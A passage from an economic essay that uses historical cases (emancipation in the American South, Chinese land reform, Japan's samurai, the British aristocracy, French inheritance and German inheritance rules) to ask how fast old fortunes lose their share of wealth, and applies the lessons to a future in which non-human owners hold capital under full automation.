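Most of the families on the rich lists declined gradually, but wars and revolutions have sometimes stripped an elite of its assets within a few years. Researchers can then see how much the descendants rebuilt without those assets. If money alone kept families rich, the children of dispossessed parents should not have recovered.

### Slaveholders in the American South

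In 1860, legal ownership of enslaved people made up about half the wealth of white Southerners. The Civil War ended that ownership by 1865, and owners outside Washington, D.C., received no compensation. They lost a claim on other people's labour, and control of that labour passed to the freed people.

*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) follows the owners' families through the American census. It links about 200,000 white Southern household heads from 1860 to 1870, 350,000 of their sons to 1900, and 130,000 grandsons to 1940.

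Between 1860 and 1870, the median wealth of white Southern households fell by 38 per cent, and wealth at the 90th percentile fell by 75 per cent. Emancipation caused only part of this fall, since land prices also dropped by 60 per cent in the Deep South. To isolate its effect, the researchers compared households that had been equally rich in 1860 but held different assets, some mostly slaves and others mostly land, livestock or shops. They could find only about a third of slaveholders in the main census, so they relied largely on surnames to infer who had owned slaves. A Barksdale, for example, was more likely to have been a slaveholder than a Bentley.

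Near the top of the wealth distribution, men with slaveholder surnames had about 15 per cent less wealth in 1870 than other men who had been equally rich in 1860. This figure understates slaveholders' losses because some men with those surnames owned no slaves and some men without them did. Actual slaveholders ended up with an estimated 38 per cent less than equally rich men who had owned none, a growth gap of nearly 5 per cent a year for a decade. In the American Economic Association interview *The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War* (2021), Boustan puts the extra loss at about 20 per cent for slaveholders in general and 50 to 70 per cent for the largest slaveholders.

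By 1900, the sons showed no such gap. About half of all wealth at the time was inherited, so if parents had passed on only money, the sons should still have been 5 to 8 per cent behind. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a gap that large. In the published version, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) write slightly more cautiously that the sons had "almost entirely recovered".

The second column of this table compares likely slaveholders with equally rich Southerners. The third compares Southerners who probably owned no slaves with equally rich Northerners.

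| Generation | Likely slaveholding families | Other Southern families, compared with the North |
|---|---|---|
| Fathers, 1870 | up to 15% less wealth | 39–61% less wealth |
| Sons, 1900 | no clear gap; 5–15% more wealth in the richest tenth | 12–26% less wealth |
| Grandsons, 1940 | 2–5 points more likely to have white-collar jobs | 6–10% lower income |

The families of slaveholders caught up with their neighbours while the region as a whole lagged behind the North. Ager and colleagues attribute the regional gap to less productive farming and slower industrialisation. Years of slower growth affected the South for longer than the one-off seizure did.

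The figures for sons are estimates, because the census stopped asking about total wealth after 1870. The researchers gave each son the median 1870 wealth of people with his occupation in his county or state. A merchant with one small shop and a merchant with ten large ones would count as equally rich if they lived in the same state. So the results show that slaveholders' sons held the kinds of jobs that wealthier people held, but not that they had rebuilt their fathers' fortunes.

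Historians also disagree about what happened to the richest Southerners. C. Vann Woodward argued that the war destroyed the planters as a ruling class, and cited research on 254 Southern industrialists, about 80 per cent of whom had parents who owned no slaves. Dupont and Rosenbloom found much more turnover among the richest Southerners than among the richest Northerners in the 1860s. Jonathan Wiener followed more than 200 wealthy planters in western Alabama and found that they were no less likely to stay in the local elite after the war than before it. Some of these findings are compatible, since a family can drop out of the richest group and still do as well as other families that were equally rich before the war.

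### How the slaveholders' sons recovered

The confiscation was partial. Most planters kept their land, and by 1866 Congress had dropped proposals to redistribute it. But land alone cannot explain the recovery, because sons also caught up in urban counties. Likely slaveholders there lost up to 35 per cent of their wealth relative to equally rich neighbours, many of whom owned shops or factories.

Ager and colleagues think social networks are the most likely explanation. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry the daughters of other slaveholders, often from families that had lost less than their own. Relatives and in-laws could provide capital or introductions to employers when Southern credit markets had collapsed. In North Carolina, more than 60 per cent of textile-mill owners came from prominent planter or other farming families. Edward Copelan, whose plantation family in Georgia lost much of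 its wealth, left farming to work as a clerk and became a successful merchant.

The researchers found less support for other explanations. Inherited ability seemed unlikely because the results held when they controlled for differences between surnames, although this removes only what whole families share. Experience of managing plantation labour also seemed unlikely to matter much, because sons recovered in counties that grew little cotton. Slaveholders did not have significantly fewer children after the war, so there was little sign that smaller families had left more for each heir.

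Politics probably helped too. Planters lobbied for laws that gave landowners first claim on tenants' crops and made it harder for freed people to leave an employer. These laws let former slaveholders regain some of their income from other people's labour, but only while they needed that labour and could influence the law.

The Southern result fits Clark and Cummins's distinction between latent status and luck. Emancipation reduced the owners' wealth without changing whatever else they passed on, so little of the loss carried over to their children. Windfalls seem to fade in the same way. Ager and colleagues cite Bleakley and Ferrie's finding that men who won land in Georgia's 1832 lottery did not pass the extra wealth to their descendants. They also cite a contrary case from the British Cape Colony, where slaveholders who received less compensation had sons who died younger.

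### China after two upheavals

China's confiscation was more complete. Land reform around 1950 took farmland from landlords and gave it to poorer peasants, and the state took over private firms soon afterwards. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, the government also attacked the old elite's educational advantages by suspending university entrance examinations and sending many young people to work in the countryside.

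In *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (2021), the economist Alberto Alesina and his co-authors combined archival records with modern census and survey data. They found that the two campaigns made people more equal in the short run. But people whose grandparents belonged to the pre-revolution elite now earn about 16 per cent more than others and have about 11 per cent more years of schooling.

That advantage is surprising after such a thorough confiscation, but it is a small fraction of the grandparents' advantage. Suppose the grandparents had five times the average income. Measured in logarithms, the grandchildren's 16 per cent advantage is about 9 per cent of their grandparents', which implies a *b* of about 0.30 over two generations. If the grandparents started with a larger advantage, *b* would be lower.

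Alesina and his co-authors attribute the recovery to knowledge, skills and values that parents passed on, and to family ties that survived the campaigns. Hidden assets are a less likely explanation, because families could not conceal farmland. Skills and values became more profitable when universities resumed entrance examinations in 1977 and the government allowed private business to grow. People earned income from them mainly by working for an employer or in their own firms.

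The survey evidence misses families with no descendants in mainland China. Some landlords died in the campaigns, and others fled to Hong Kong or Taiwan. Those who remained may have been better or worse at recovering than those who left, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

The collapse of the Ming dynasty in 1644 had a similar outcome. Shiue and Keller (2025), in *People versus Places*, study it using genealogies from central China. Elite families lost influence at once, but their descendants regained it under the Qing dynasty that followed. The regions that suffered the most destruction stayed behind, much as the American South did.

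Shiue and Keller link the families' recovery to the civil service examinations, which gave access to government office. Families that suffered more from the destruction moved further toward examination careers and passed that ambition on more strongly to their children. After losing power and property, they invested in education, which an army could not seize but which was valuable only because the state needed educated officials.

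### Japan's samurai after 1868

Japan's samurai were a hereditary class of warriors and officials. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, the new government abolished their privileges and in 1876 replaced their hereditary stipends with bonds. Yasuda (1969), in *Samurai Descendants and Social Mobility*, notes that the reforms soon made more than 90 per cent of the population socially and legally equal, though not economically equal.

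Clark and Ishii (2012), in *Social Mobility in Japan, 1868–2012*, looked for rare samurai surnames among modern Japanese elites and found that people with these names were still over-represented in high-status occupations more than a century after the reforms. Samurai families probably kept their status through education and salaried work, again, since many samurai could read and had administrative experience when the new state was hiring officials, teachers and army officers.

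This is the weakest case. The bonds gave samurai some compensation, so their experience is limited evidence about outright confiscation. Also, over-representation in the professions measures status rather than wealth, and a professor with a samurai surname may have inherited no property.

Surnames are an unreliable guide to descent in Japan, too. In the 1870s the government required commoners to take surnames, and any who chose a samurai name would make samurai status look less persistent than it was. Adopting sons could make elite status look more persistent. *Elite Formation and Family Structure in Prewar Japan* (2025), which uses *Who's Who* entries, finds that elite families often adopted a son as a husband for their eldest daughter, to continue the family line. If families picked promising young men, a surname could stay prominent partly because talented outsiders kept taking it.

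The same *Who's Who* records suggest that elite status ran strongly in families after the old class system had ended. Elite men's sons were about 30 times as likely to join the elite as men in general. If one man in a thousand belonged to the elite, though, those sons would have had only a 3 per cent chance of joining it. Not all of these fathers were samurai, so the figure cannot show how well the samurai recovered.

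### Whether recovery depends on paid work

In these cases, families often recovered after losing their assets, which is reassuring for anyone worried about a sudden loss. But they seem to have recovered mainly by working, which full automation would make impossible.

The first lesson holds better for status than for wealth. Descendants regained good jobs, schooling or influence, but none of these studies shows that they regained their ancestors' share of all capital.

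The second lesson is also less certain than it looks, because researchers mostly measured recovery by occupation, education and earnings. A family that got rich again by holding land while its price rose would barely show up in such data. Families can pass on wealth in ways other than raising their children's income, as the Norwegian adoptees show. Their parents' wealth increased their own wealth but had no detectable effect on their income.

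Even so, wages can do much to restore a family's relative wealth after a loss. Suppose two families each have $1 million and one loses half. If both then save $20,000 a year from wages, after 30 years the poorer family will have $1.1 million and the other $1.6 million, ignoring investment returns. The poorer family's wealth will have risen from 50 to 69 per cent of the other's. Without wages, the ratio would stay at one half, as in the earlier example of Anna and Ben.

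Networks could partly replace wages for an individual family, because a relative's money is useful even to someone with no job. *The intergenerational effects of a large wealth shock*, an early version of the Southern study, emphasises that networks helped sons get both credit and employment. Full automation would remove the employment but not the credit.

Humanity as a whole could not recover in this way. A ruined planter's son who married into a family that had lost less benefited from its money, but the marriage did not increase the two families' combined wealth. If non-human owners had taken half of all capital, people could regain their share only by earning higher returns or spending a smaller fraction of their wealth than those owners, or by using political power to get assets back.

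### How often states confiscate wealth

There is no register of confiscations, but a rough count gives an order of magnitude. Since about 1525, England, France and Russia have had at least five large seizures between them:

- England closed its monasteries and took their property in 1536–41.
- Parliament seized land from the Crown, the Church and royalists in the 1640s and 1650s.
- France nationalised Church land in 1789 and then took the property of nobles who had fled.
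- Russia took over the Church's estates in 1764.
- The Bolsheviks seized land, banks and factories from 1917.

Five seizures in fifteen country-centuries is an average of one per country every 300 years. If they occurred at random at that rate, a country would have about a 28 per cent chance of at least one in any century. All five affected Church endowments, but only three affected private fortunes on a large scale. For private fortunes, the rate is therefore one per country every 500 years, and the chance of at least one large-scale seizure in any century is about 18 per cent.

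These estimates are very weak. Counting only seizures of nearly all large private fortunes would leave just the Russian Revolution and cut the chance to about 6 per cent a century. Adding smaller seizures, or counting the French ones separately, would raise it. The three countries are not a random sample, and it is unclear how to count seizures that governments later reversed or paid for. For example, England returned much of the seized land after 1660, and Britain paid slaveholders £20 million when it abolished slavery in most of its empire.

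Owners have been poor at predicting confiscation. Slave prices in the American South more than doubled in the 1850s and peaked in the summer of 1860, less than a year before the war. Ager and colleagues see no sign in these prices that buyers expected emancipation, even though they stood to lose everything they had paid.

Averaged over centuries, the annual loss from confiscation appears to be smaller than the growth gaps in many of the rich lists. If an elite loses half its wealth to seizure every 300 years, the average loss is about 0.23 per cent a year, and if it loses nine-tenths, about 0.77 per cent. These averages understate the danger, because an elite may lose nothing for two centuries and then most of its wealth in a year.

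The count roughly shows how secure property has been against human governments, but it includes no cases of a non-human owner taking property.

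## How growth changes persistence: British landowners and French inheritance

Britain's great landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with their estates intact and Parliament under their control, and no government confiscated their land during it. Their later history is the nearest precedent for a propertied class facing a jump in economic growth, so it helps test whether growth alone speeds the relative decline of old fortunes.

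### The argument from the aristocracy

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* bases much of its forecast on this history. It claims that before industrialisation a small landowning class held almost all the capital in most societies. Within 100 to 200 years, the aristocracy had a minor role at best, even though industry needed huge investments, which should have most benefited people who already had capital. In many countries this change happened peacefully.

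The essay's explanation includes the arrival of new kinds of capital, which landowners mostly did not own, and growth itself. If existing owners capture less than all of the new wealth, their share shrinks with every round of investment, and faster growth means more rounds per decade. The essay claims that they probably capture less than half, but gives no data for this.

The essay can be right even if, as people often reply, the heirs of European nobles are still rich. An heir with £10 million is rich whether the family once owned a thousandth of the country's wealth or a millionth. The reply also depends on who counts as an aristocrat. England had only 168 peers in 1707, but Lindert (1986), in *Unequal English Wealth since 1670*, counts about 25,000 households headed by men with the rank of gentleman or above. Looking only at people who have a title today leaves out most descendants of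 that larger group.

The essay's starting point is too extreme for England. Lindert estimates that land made up almost half of households' net worth in the late seventeenth century, so even a class that owned all the land and nothing else would have held only about half of all wealth.

### Landowners before 1914

The historian Bruce Campbell estimated that English landlords' income from land was 17 per cent of national income in 1688, 19 per cent in 1759 and 15 per cent in 1801 (in a table reproduced by the University of Toronto). Between 1759 and 1801, the share fell by about 0.5 per cent a year.

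Landlords' share of national income fell in those years, but they did not become poorer. Their income rose from £12.4 million to £29.4 million, while national income almost tripled. Much of the increase was inflation, but rents did well compared with wages. Clark (2002), in *Land rental values and the agrarian economy*, finds that income shifted rapidly from wages to landowners around 1800.

Wealth shows a similar pattern. Lindert estimated the average personal estate (everything except land and buildings) of different classes from samples of probate records. After inflation, the average for titled households grew about 17-fold between 1740 and 1875, while the average for all men grew a little under fivefold. Titled households therefore went from about 4 times the average for all men to more than 15 times.

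Titled households did less well as a class than those averages suggest. Their number stayed near 25,000 while the number of adult men grew roughly fourfold. Multiplying the averages by the number of households suggests that the class's share of personal wealth fell by perhaps a fifth over 135 years, or about 0.2 per cent a year. Lindert warns that some of the rise in the averages may not be real, because people may have become more likely to call a man a gentleman if he was rich.

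Personal estate excludes land, which fell from almost half of household net worth in the late seventeenth century to 18 per cent in the 1870s. An owner who held only land, and whose land rose in value at the same rate as land in general, would have lost almost two-thirds of their share of the country's wealth over about 200 years, which is also about 0.5 per cent a year.

Landowners also bought company stock and government bonds, so their share is not the same as land's share. Evans, a historian of landed society, writes that the landed interest was far from eclipsed in the first phase of industrialisation. Great landowners were buying out smaller ones, and in 1873 about 7,000 people owned more than 80 per cent of the land in the United Kingdom.

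Merchants, financiers and industrialists joined the landowners at the top, but a century of industrial growth did not reduce the share of wealth held by the top as a whole. In Lindert's preferred estimates, the richest 5 per cent of households held 73 per cent of net worth in 1670 and 74 per cent in 1875. The share of the richest 1 per cent rose from 49 to 61 per cent.

### The fall after 1918

Probate records give a more continuous picture of the peerage. W. D. Rubinstein's earlier work on British fortunes counted the landed millionaires and half-millionaires who died in each period, but he rarely adjusted for inflation. Half a million pounds in 1850 was worth more than a million in 1950, so unadjusted counts are a poor guide to relative wealth.

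Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, collected probate values for about three-quarters of the hereditary peers who died between 1858 and 2018. They compared each value with prices and with GDP per person. Peers' wealth began to decline only after the First World War. The turning point was about 1922 when peers are dated by the year they inherited the title, and about 1935 when they are dated by the year they died.

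*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) dates the serious decline later, to the Second World War. The peerage kept admitting new members by royal favour, which is partly why the decline is hard to date. Businessmen who received titles were much richer than the old landed peers, so they hid the losses of older families between the wars. Gomez measured the same replacement effect in rich lists.

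This time the peers became poorer in absolute as well as relative terms. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, their mean wealth in today's money fell from more than £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million. From the 1980s it recovered to Victorian levels in real terms but not in relative terms. If a fortune only keeps its purchasing power for a century while other people's wealth grows by 2 per cent a year, it loses about 86 per cent of its relative size.

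Bond and Morton find that peers shared this decline with other rich people. The richest 1 per cent of Britons owned about 70 per cent of the country's wealth in the early twentieth century and less than 20 per cent in the early 1980s. For each 1 per cent fall in that share, peers' wealth relative to GDP per person fell by about 1.7 per cent, which implies that their relative wealth fell by more than 3 per cent a year.

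The table shows the growth gap implied by each fall. The last column shows how long that gap, if constant, would take to reduce the human-owned share of capital from 99 per cent to 50 per cent.

| Share | Change | Yearly fall in the share | Growth gap per year | Years from 99% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords' share of English income, 1759–1801 | 19% to 15% | 0.5% | 0.6% | about 710 |
| Titled households' share of personal wealth, 1740–1875 | down by about a fifth | 0.2% | 0.2% | about 2,300 |
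| Land's share of net worth, late 1600s–1870s | almost 50% to 18% | 0.5% | 0.8% | about 600 |
| Land's share of net worth, 1875–1973 | 18% to 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.6% | about 280 |
| Richest 1% of Britons' share of wealth, 1918–82 | 70% to 20% | 2.0% | 3.5% | about 130 |

The growth gap and the yearly fall differ most for the richest 1 per cent because they started with 70 per cent of all wealth, and a large share falls slowly at first.

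The last figure is probably too high, because some wealth was hidden. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* cites an estimate by the economic historian Neil Cummins that trusts and other hiding places account for 20 to 32 per cent of the recorded decline in the richest Britons' wealth up to 1992. If that correction applies directly to the share of the richest 1 per cent, the growth gap falls to between 2.2 and 2.6 per cent.

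So the essay is about right that the aristocracy lost its economic dominance within 200 years, but the timing does not fit growth as the main cause. The gaps were below 1 per cent a year during the 150 years in which Britain industrialised. The steep fall came later, in a period of wars and high taxes.

### Why landowners lost ground

**New kinds of capital.** In Campbell's figures, landlords' share of rural income rose from 30 to 35 per cent between 1759 and 1801, but rural income fell from 61 to 42 per cent of national income as trade and industry grew. In Lindert's data, real estate of all kinds fell from about 61 per cent of household assets in the late seventeenth century to about 42 per cent in 1875.

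**Low diversification.** An owner can avoid this loss by holding some of every kind of asset. The historian F. M. L. Thompson estimated that by the 1920s landowners earned about 3 per cent on land, while securities paid 7 to 8 per cent. Leaving aside changes in asset prices, an investor who earned 4.5 points more each year and reinvested it all would be almost four times as rich after 30 years as one who kept the land.

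Bond and Morton find no link between peers' wealth and farmland prices, and infer that many peers had moved money out of land by the second half of the nineteenth century. This evidence is weaker than it looks because their probate figures leave out land under strict settlement, a legal arrangement that limited what heirs could do with the family estate and covered much of the great families' land. They reply that income from settled land ended up in the peers' personal wealth, but figures that omit so much land probably still understate its importance.

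An individual landowner could diversify by selling a farm to a brewer and buying railway shares. Humans as a group could not diversify by trading with each other, because one of them would still hold the old asset. They would have to finance new kinds of capital as they appeared, or buy them from non-human owners.

Many landed families had mortgaged their estates to pay for houses, dowries and allowances for relatives. When land loses value, a mortgage makes the owner's percentage loss larger. The owner of a £100,000 estate with a £40,000 mortgage has net wealth of £60,000. If the land loses half its value, the owner is left with £10,000, a fall of 83 per cent. Rents also fell in bad years, while interest payments did not. The historian J. V. Beckett concluded that debt caused hardship for many families but few went bankrupt.

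**The fall in farm prices.** From the 1870s, cheap American wheat, foreign wool and refrigerated food reached Britain. Thompson found that many landowners' farm income dropped steeply in the 15 to 20 years after 1878, sometimes by half. A fall by half over that period is a loss of about 3.5 to 4.6 per cent a year. Farmland prices eventually fell by almost two-thirds.

Probate records show that peers' personal wealth rose in real terms during this depression and held steady relative to GDP per person. Older histories date the aristocracy's decline from the same years. Both accounts may be partly right, since a squire with a single heavily mortgaged estate had much less protection than a duke with coal mines and London property.

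The top rate of tax on large estates was 8 per cent when the government introduced estate duty in 1894. It reached 40 per cent in 1920, 65 per cent by 1941 and 80 per cent after the Second World War. If a family pays a fraction τ of its fortune in tax once every 30 years, the average yearly loss is −ln(1 − τ)/30. That is 0.3 per cent a year at a tax rate of 8 per cent, 1.7 per cent at 40 per cent and 5.4 per cent at 80 per cent.

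These are upper limits, because only the largest estates paid the top rate and families could avoid it with gifts and trusts. Still, peers who inherited their titles after the 1920 increase left nearly £10 million less, in 2018 prices, than expected from the earlier trend, which suggests that the tax had some effect. Bond and Morton think that tax avoidance explains much of the link between tax rates and recorded wealth, so the families' true losses may have been smaller.

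Taxes, imports and debts moved wealth from British landowners to other people. Landowners also lost share because they did not own new kinds of capital, and only this cause applies easily to a forecast of the human-owned share of capital. Before 1914, it reduced the landowners' share by less than 1 per cent a year.

### *r* minus *g*

The economist Thomas Piketty attributes the persistence of old wealth to the difference between *r*, the rate of return on capital, and *g*, the growth rate of the economy. *Wealth and Inheritance in the Long Run* (Piketty and Zucman, 2014) shows that in a wide range of models, both the amount and the concentration of inherited wealth increase with *r* − *g*, with *r* measured after tax.

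Suppose an heir has €1 million and earns 5 per cent a year on it, or €50,000. If the economy grows by 1 per cent a year, the heir can keep pace by reinvesting €10,000 and spend the other €40,000. If the economy grows by 4 per cent, the heir must reinvest €40,000 and can spend only €10,000.

When the country's total wealth grows at the same rate as its economy, a small group's share falls each year by about

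*c* − (*r* − *g*),

where *c* is the fraction of its wealth that it spends. If the heir spends 3 per cent, the family's share rises by 1 per cent a year when *g* is 1 per cent. When *g* is 4 per cent, the share falls by 2 per cent a year and halves in about 35 years.

In the growth-gap model, faster growth lowers a group's share only if it widens the gap by raising other owners' wealth more than the group's own.

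### The French inheritance flow

France has taxed and recorded inheritances in detail since the Revolution, which makes it possible to measure how much wealth passes from the dead to the living each year. Piketty (2011), in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Inheritance*, expresses this flow as a fraction of national income. It is the product of three numbers:

inheritance flow = β × *m* × μ.

Here β is the ratio of total wealth to yearly national income, *m* is the fraction of adults who die each year, and μ is the average wealth of people who die divided by the average wealth of living adults. If total wealth is worth six years of national income, 2 per cent of adults die each year, and those who die are on average 1.5 times as rich as living adults, the inheritance flow is 6 × 0.02 × 1.5, or 18 per cent of national income.

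Faster growth lowers the ratio of wealth to income, β, which in the long run equals the saving rate divided by the growth rate. Piketty and Zucman (2014) calculate in *Capital is Back* that, with a saving rate of 10 per cent, wealth is worth six years of income when growth is 1.5 per cent but only three when it is 3 per cent. Past savings are worth less relative to income when income has grown a lot since people saved.

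Growth can also lower μ, because old people saved out of lower incomes than young people earn today. If β fell from 6 to 3 and μ from 1.5 to 1, with the same death rate, the inheritance flow would drop from 18 to 6 per cent of national income.

The measured flow changed by even more than this:

| Period | Inheritance flow as a share of French national income |
|---|---|
| 1820–1910 | 20–25% |
| 1950 | under 5% |
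| 2010 | about 15% |
| 2050 (projection) | 20–25% |

The table makes fast growth look more responsible for the collapse of French inheritance than it was. Growth was about 1 per cent a year in the nineteenth century and about 5 per cent in the three decades after the Second World War, but the inheritance flow had already reached its low point by 1950, before most of the fast growth. War damage, inflation, nationalisation and new taxes had reduced private wealth first. Fast growth can help to explain why inheritance then took so long to recover.

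Alvaredo, Garbinti and Piketty (2015) find a similar pattern in the inherited fraction of private wealth in Europe. It was 70 to 80 per cent until 1910, fell to 30 to 40 per cent in 1950–80 after the shocks of 1914–45, and rose to 50 to 60 per cent by around 2010. Between the midpoints of these ranges, the fraction fell from 75 per cent in 1910 to 35 per cent in 1950, or about 1.9 per cent a year, which is close to the yearly fall in the share of the richest Britons.

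Neither series shows whether particular families stayed rich. The inheritance flow could remain high even if every rich family lost its fortune to another family, as long as the new owners left it to their children. A large flow means that inheritance strongly affects who is rich now, but it is weaker evidence about whose great-grandchildren will be rich.

### When growth dilutes old wealth

Growth dilutes old fortunes when people outside the old families own the new capital. Suppose a country has a national income of €100 billion, and old families own all of its €600 billion of wealth. The return is 5 per cent, so these families receive €30 billion and workers receive the other €70 billion. The families spend €24 billion and save €6 billion, so their wealth grows by 1 per cent.

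If the economy grows by 1 per cent a year, the families' saving is enough to keep wealth at six times income, and they continue to own all of it. If it grows by 3 per cent, wealth must rise by €18 billion in the first year to keep that ratio. The families' saving provides €6 billion, and the other €12 billion comes from workers who save part of their wages and from founders whose new firms become valuable. The old families then own €606 billion out of €618 billion, or 98.1 per cent. At this rate their share halves in about 35 years.

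The result changes if the return rises along with growth. At a return of 7 per cent, the families receive €42 billion. If they still spend €24 billion, they can save the €18 billion needed to finance all the growth themselves. Their share stays at 100 per cent, even though the economy grows three times as fast. Higher growth often does raise returns, because firms compete for capital to expand, and people who expect to be richer later need a better return to save now.

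A higher average return does not protect owners who earn less than the average. If the old families hold only farmland returning 5 per cent while new firms raise the average to 7, the founders of those firms receive the extra return and the families fall behind as before.

British history gives mixed evidence on whether rising wages dilute the elite's share of wealth. Clark finds in *The Macroeconomic Aggregates for England, 1209-2008* that real wages grew faster than output per person from the Industrial Revolution onward, and that unskilled workers gained the most from growth until recently. If workers had saved much of this gain, the rich should have lost part of their share of wealth. Lindert's estimates show no such loss before 1914, so workers seem to have spent most of the gain. New fortunes in trade and industry did more than wages to dilute the landed class's share.

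Under full automation, workers would have no wages to save, so new firms would be the only one of the example's two channels left. Who would own those firms is an open question.

### Objections and Piketty's restatement

Even when returns exceed the growth rate, old fortunes may not grow relative to the economy, because spending and taxes can use up the difference. Arnott and colleagues make a version of this objection when they list the drains on family wealth.

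The long-run formula for β is also less reliable than it looks, because it assumes a fixed saving rate. With growth of 0.5 per cent and a saving rate of 10 per cent, wealth would eventually equal 20 years of national income. People would probably save less long before then, so slow growth may increase the weight of old wealth by less than the formula implies.

Sources also disagree about what drove the recovery of wealth since 1970. *Capital is Back* (Piketty and Zucman, 2013) found that total wealth in rich countries rose from two or three years of national income in 1970 to between four and six in 2010, and attributes this partly to slower growth and partly to a recovery in asset prices. *Most of the modern rise in the capital share is land*, a page written from the land-value-tax tradition, cites Matthew Rognlie's research for the claim that land and housing explain most of the modern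 rise in capital's share of income. It concedes that other work, on American companies, points to profits from market power instead. If the recovery came mostly from rising house prices, it shows less about how growth affects wealth in general and more about the ownership of scarce land.

The timing of equalisation in Britain also suggests that fast growth is not a strong equalising force on its own. *Where Is the Middle Class* (Cummins, 2021) uses 60 million death and probate records to show that the spread of wealth to the rest of the English population stalled in the middle of the twentieth century, even though growth was unusually fast over the next two decades.

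Piketty now puts more weight on politics. In *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later*, Piketty (2025) still describes *r* > *g* as a powerful source of inequality, but says that equally powerful institutions can overcome it. He argues that the world has moved toward equality since the late eighteenth century through revolts, wars, the vote, mass education and progressive taxes. In his view, technology and economics do not determine how unequal a society becomes. He also stresses that *r* > *g* cannot account for a very high concentration of wealth unless the rich also save a larger fraction of their income than others or earn higher returns.

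Those two conditions are the spending and return terms of the growth gap. Old European fortunes met both for most of the nineteenth century, when taxes were negligible and large estates earned far more than their owners spent. Human owners in an AI economy would fail both if AI owners spent less and invested better. A high *r* would then help faster savers most, whether human or AI.

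## How inheritance rules change persistence

The law also protected the estates of Britain's landed families from their own heirs. In the nineteenth century, the head of a great estate usually had a right only to its income during his lifetime, so he could not sell the land to pay his debts. Other inheritance rules determine how many heirs share a fortune and how much of it the state takes. Most change only which people own the wealth, but a rule that affects how much people spend, or who controls their assets, can also change the human-owned share of capital.

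### Primogeniture, entail and strict settlement

Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherits all the family's land. This keeps the estate intact, but a reckless heir can still sell it. Entail took away that power. After Parliament passed the statute *De Donis Conditionalibus* in 1285, a landowner could grant a manor to his son "and the heirs of his body". The son had the manor for life, his eldest son had it after him, and so on until the line died out. If the son sold the manor, the buyer had to give it up when the son died.

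According to Cronan's *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (2023), families held much of England's land in this way by the fifteenth century. They could not easily mortgage or exchange it, and they had little reason to improve land that would go to someone else.

By 1472, judges had accepted the common recovery as a way around entail. The heir arranged for a friend to sue him for the manor. He then called on another man to defend his title, and that man deliberately lost. The friend won the manor outright and gave it back to the heir, who could now sell it. The heir's descendants were entitled to land of equal value from the man who had lost the case, but he owned none.

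Lawyers responded with the strict settlement, which ensured that no adult held the entail, so no one could stage such a lawsuit. When the eldest son married, he exchanged his future entail for a lifetime right to the estate's income, and the entail went to his unborn children. The family had to repeat the arrangement in each generation. An eldest son could refuse, wait for his father to die and then break the entail, but Cronan thinks family expectations tended to keep the arrangement going.

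Primogeniture decides only which member of a family owns the land, so it has no direct effect on the human share of capital. Entail and strict settlement can affect that share, because they stop heirs from spending the family's capital or selling it to outsiders. A non-human buyer could have kept an entailed manor only until the seller died.

But a family that cannot sell its land also cannot move into better investments, such as the securities that paid more than twice as much as land in the 1920s. If everyone's assets were entailed, people would keep all their old capital, but their share of total capital would still fall as other owners built new kinds of capital.

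Parliament dismantled the system gradually. An act of 1833 replaced the staged lawsuit with a simple deed. The Settled Land Act of 1882 let the holder for life sell the land, but trustees had to keep the proceeds for the same heirs. Cronan describes the Law of Property Act of 1925 as the end of entail, but the clause quoted as evidence let entails continue as interests under a trust.

Bond and Morton found that the aristocracy's decline started only after the First World War. If the ban on selling land had kept them rich, their decline should have started soon after the 1882 act allowed heirs to sell it. This is weak evidence against the ban's importance, because the act let heirs change investments but not spend the capital. The separate effect of the 1925 reforms is hard to identify because death duties on large estates had already reached 40 per cent. Probate records omitted settled land,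 so an estate that came out of settlement would appear in them for the first time, which could hide part of a family's losses.

### One heir or two

Equal division leaves each heir with less than a sole heir would receive under primogeniture, but it doesn't reduce the family's total wealth. The table compares leaving a fortune to one heir with dividing it equally between two in every 30-year generation. In both cases, the country's population is constant, and the fortune starts at 100 times average wealth and grows 1 per cent a year faster than average wealth, after spending and taxes.

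| Years | Sole heir's wealth | Number of heirs if each has two children | Wealth of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times average | 1 | 100 times average |
| 30 | 135 times | 2 | 67 times |
| 60 | 182 times | 4 | 46 times |
| 90 | 246 times | 8 | 31 times |
| 150 | 448 times | 32 | 14 times |

After 150 years, the 32 heirs together own exactly as much as the sole heir, although the average heir's wealth has fallen by 1.3 per cent a year relative to other people's. For two heirs each to be as rich relative to the average as their parent was, the fortune would have to grow 2.3 per cent a year faster than average wealth, or 3.7 per cent a year faster with three heirs.

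The example assumes that the heirs' spouses bring no wealth to the marriage. If each heir instead marries someone equally rich and the couple divide their combined wealth between two children, each child inherits as much as one parent had. Equal division therefore dilutes individual fortunes mainly when rich people marry poorer ones or have more than two children.

Dividing a fortune can still reduce the family's total wealth if each new household has fixed costs. Suppose a mansion's yearly upkeep costs a fifth of average wealth. One mansion then uses less than 0.05 per cent of a fortune 448 times the average each year, but 32 mansions use 1.4 per cent. If this were in addition to the spending already in the example, it would more than cancel the family's 1 per cent advantage. Division itself leaves all the assets with people, so only extra spending of this kind could affect the human share.

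In some parts of Germany, parents had to divide land among their children, and in others they had to keep it undivided. Bartels, Jäger and Obergruber (2024), in *Long-Term Effects of Equal Sharing*, compare neighbouring places on either side of the boundaries between these areas. The boundaries cross political, religious, linguistic and geological borders, and other likely causes of growth do not change abruptly at them, so differences between the neighbouring places probably come from the inheritance rule.

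As expected, people owned land more equally where families divided it. These areas are also richer today. An earlier version of the study, Bartels, Jäger and Obergruber (2020), reports that they have higher average incomes, as well as higher incomes and wealth at the top. The researchers suggest that more equal landownership led people to combine farming with innovative industrial work and, in the long run, to start more businesses.

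So equal division did not prevent large fortunes from forming. But the study compares places, so its results do not show whether today's rich descend from the area's old landowners. The suggested explanation also depends on people earning money from work and businesses, so it may not apply under full automation.

### How fast heirs spend

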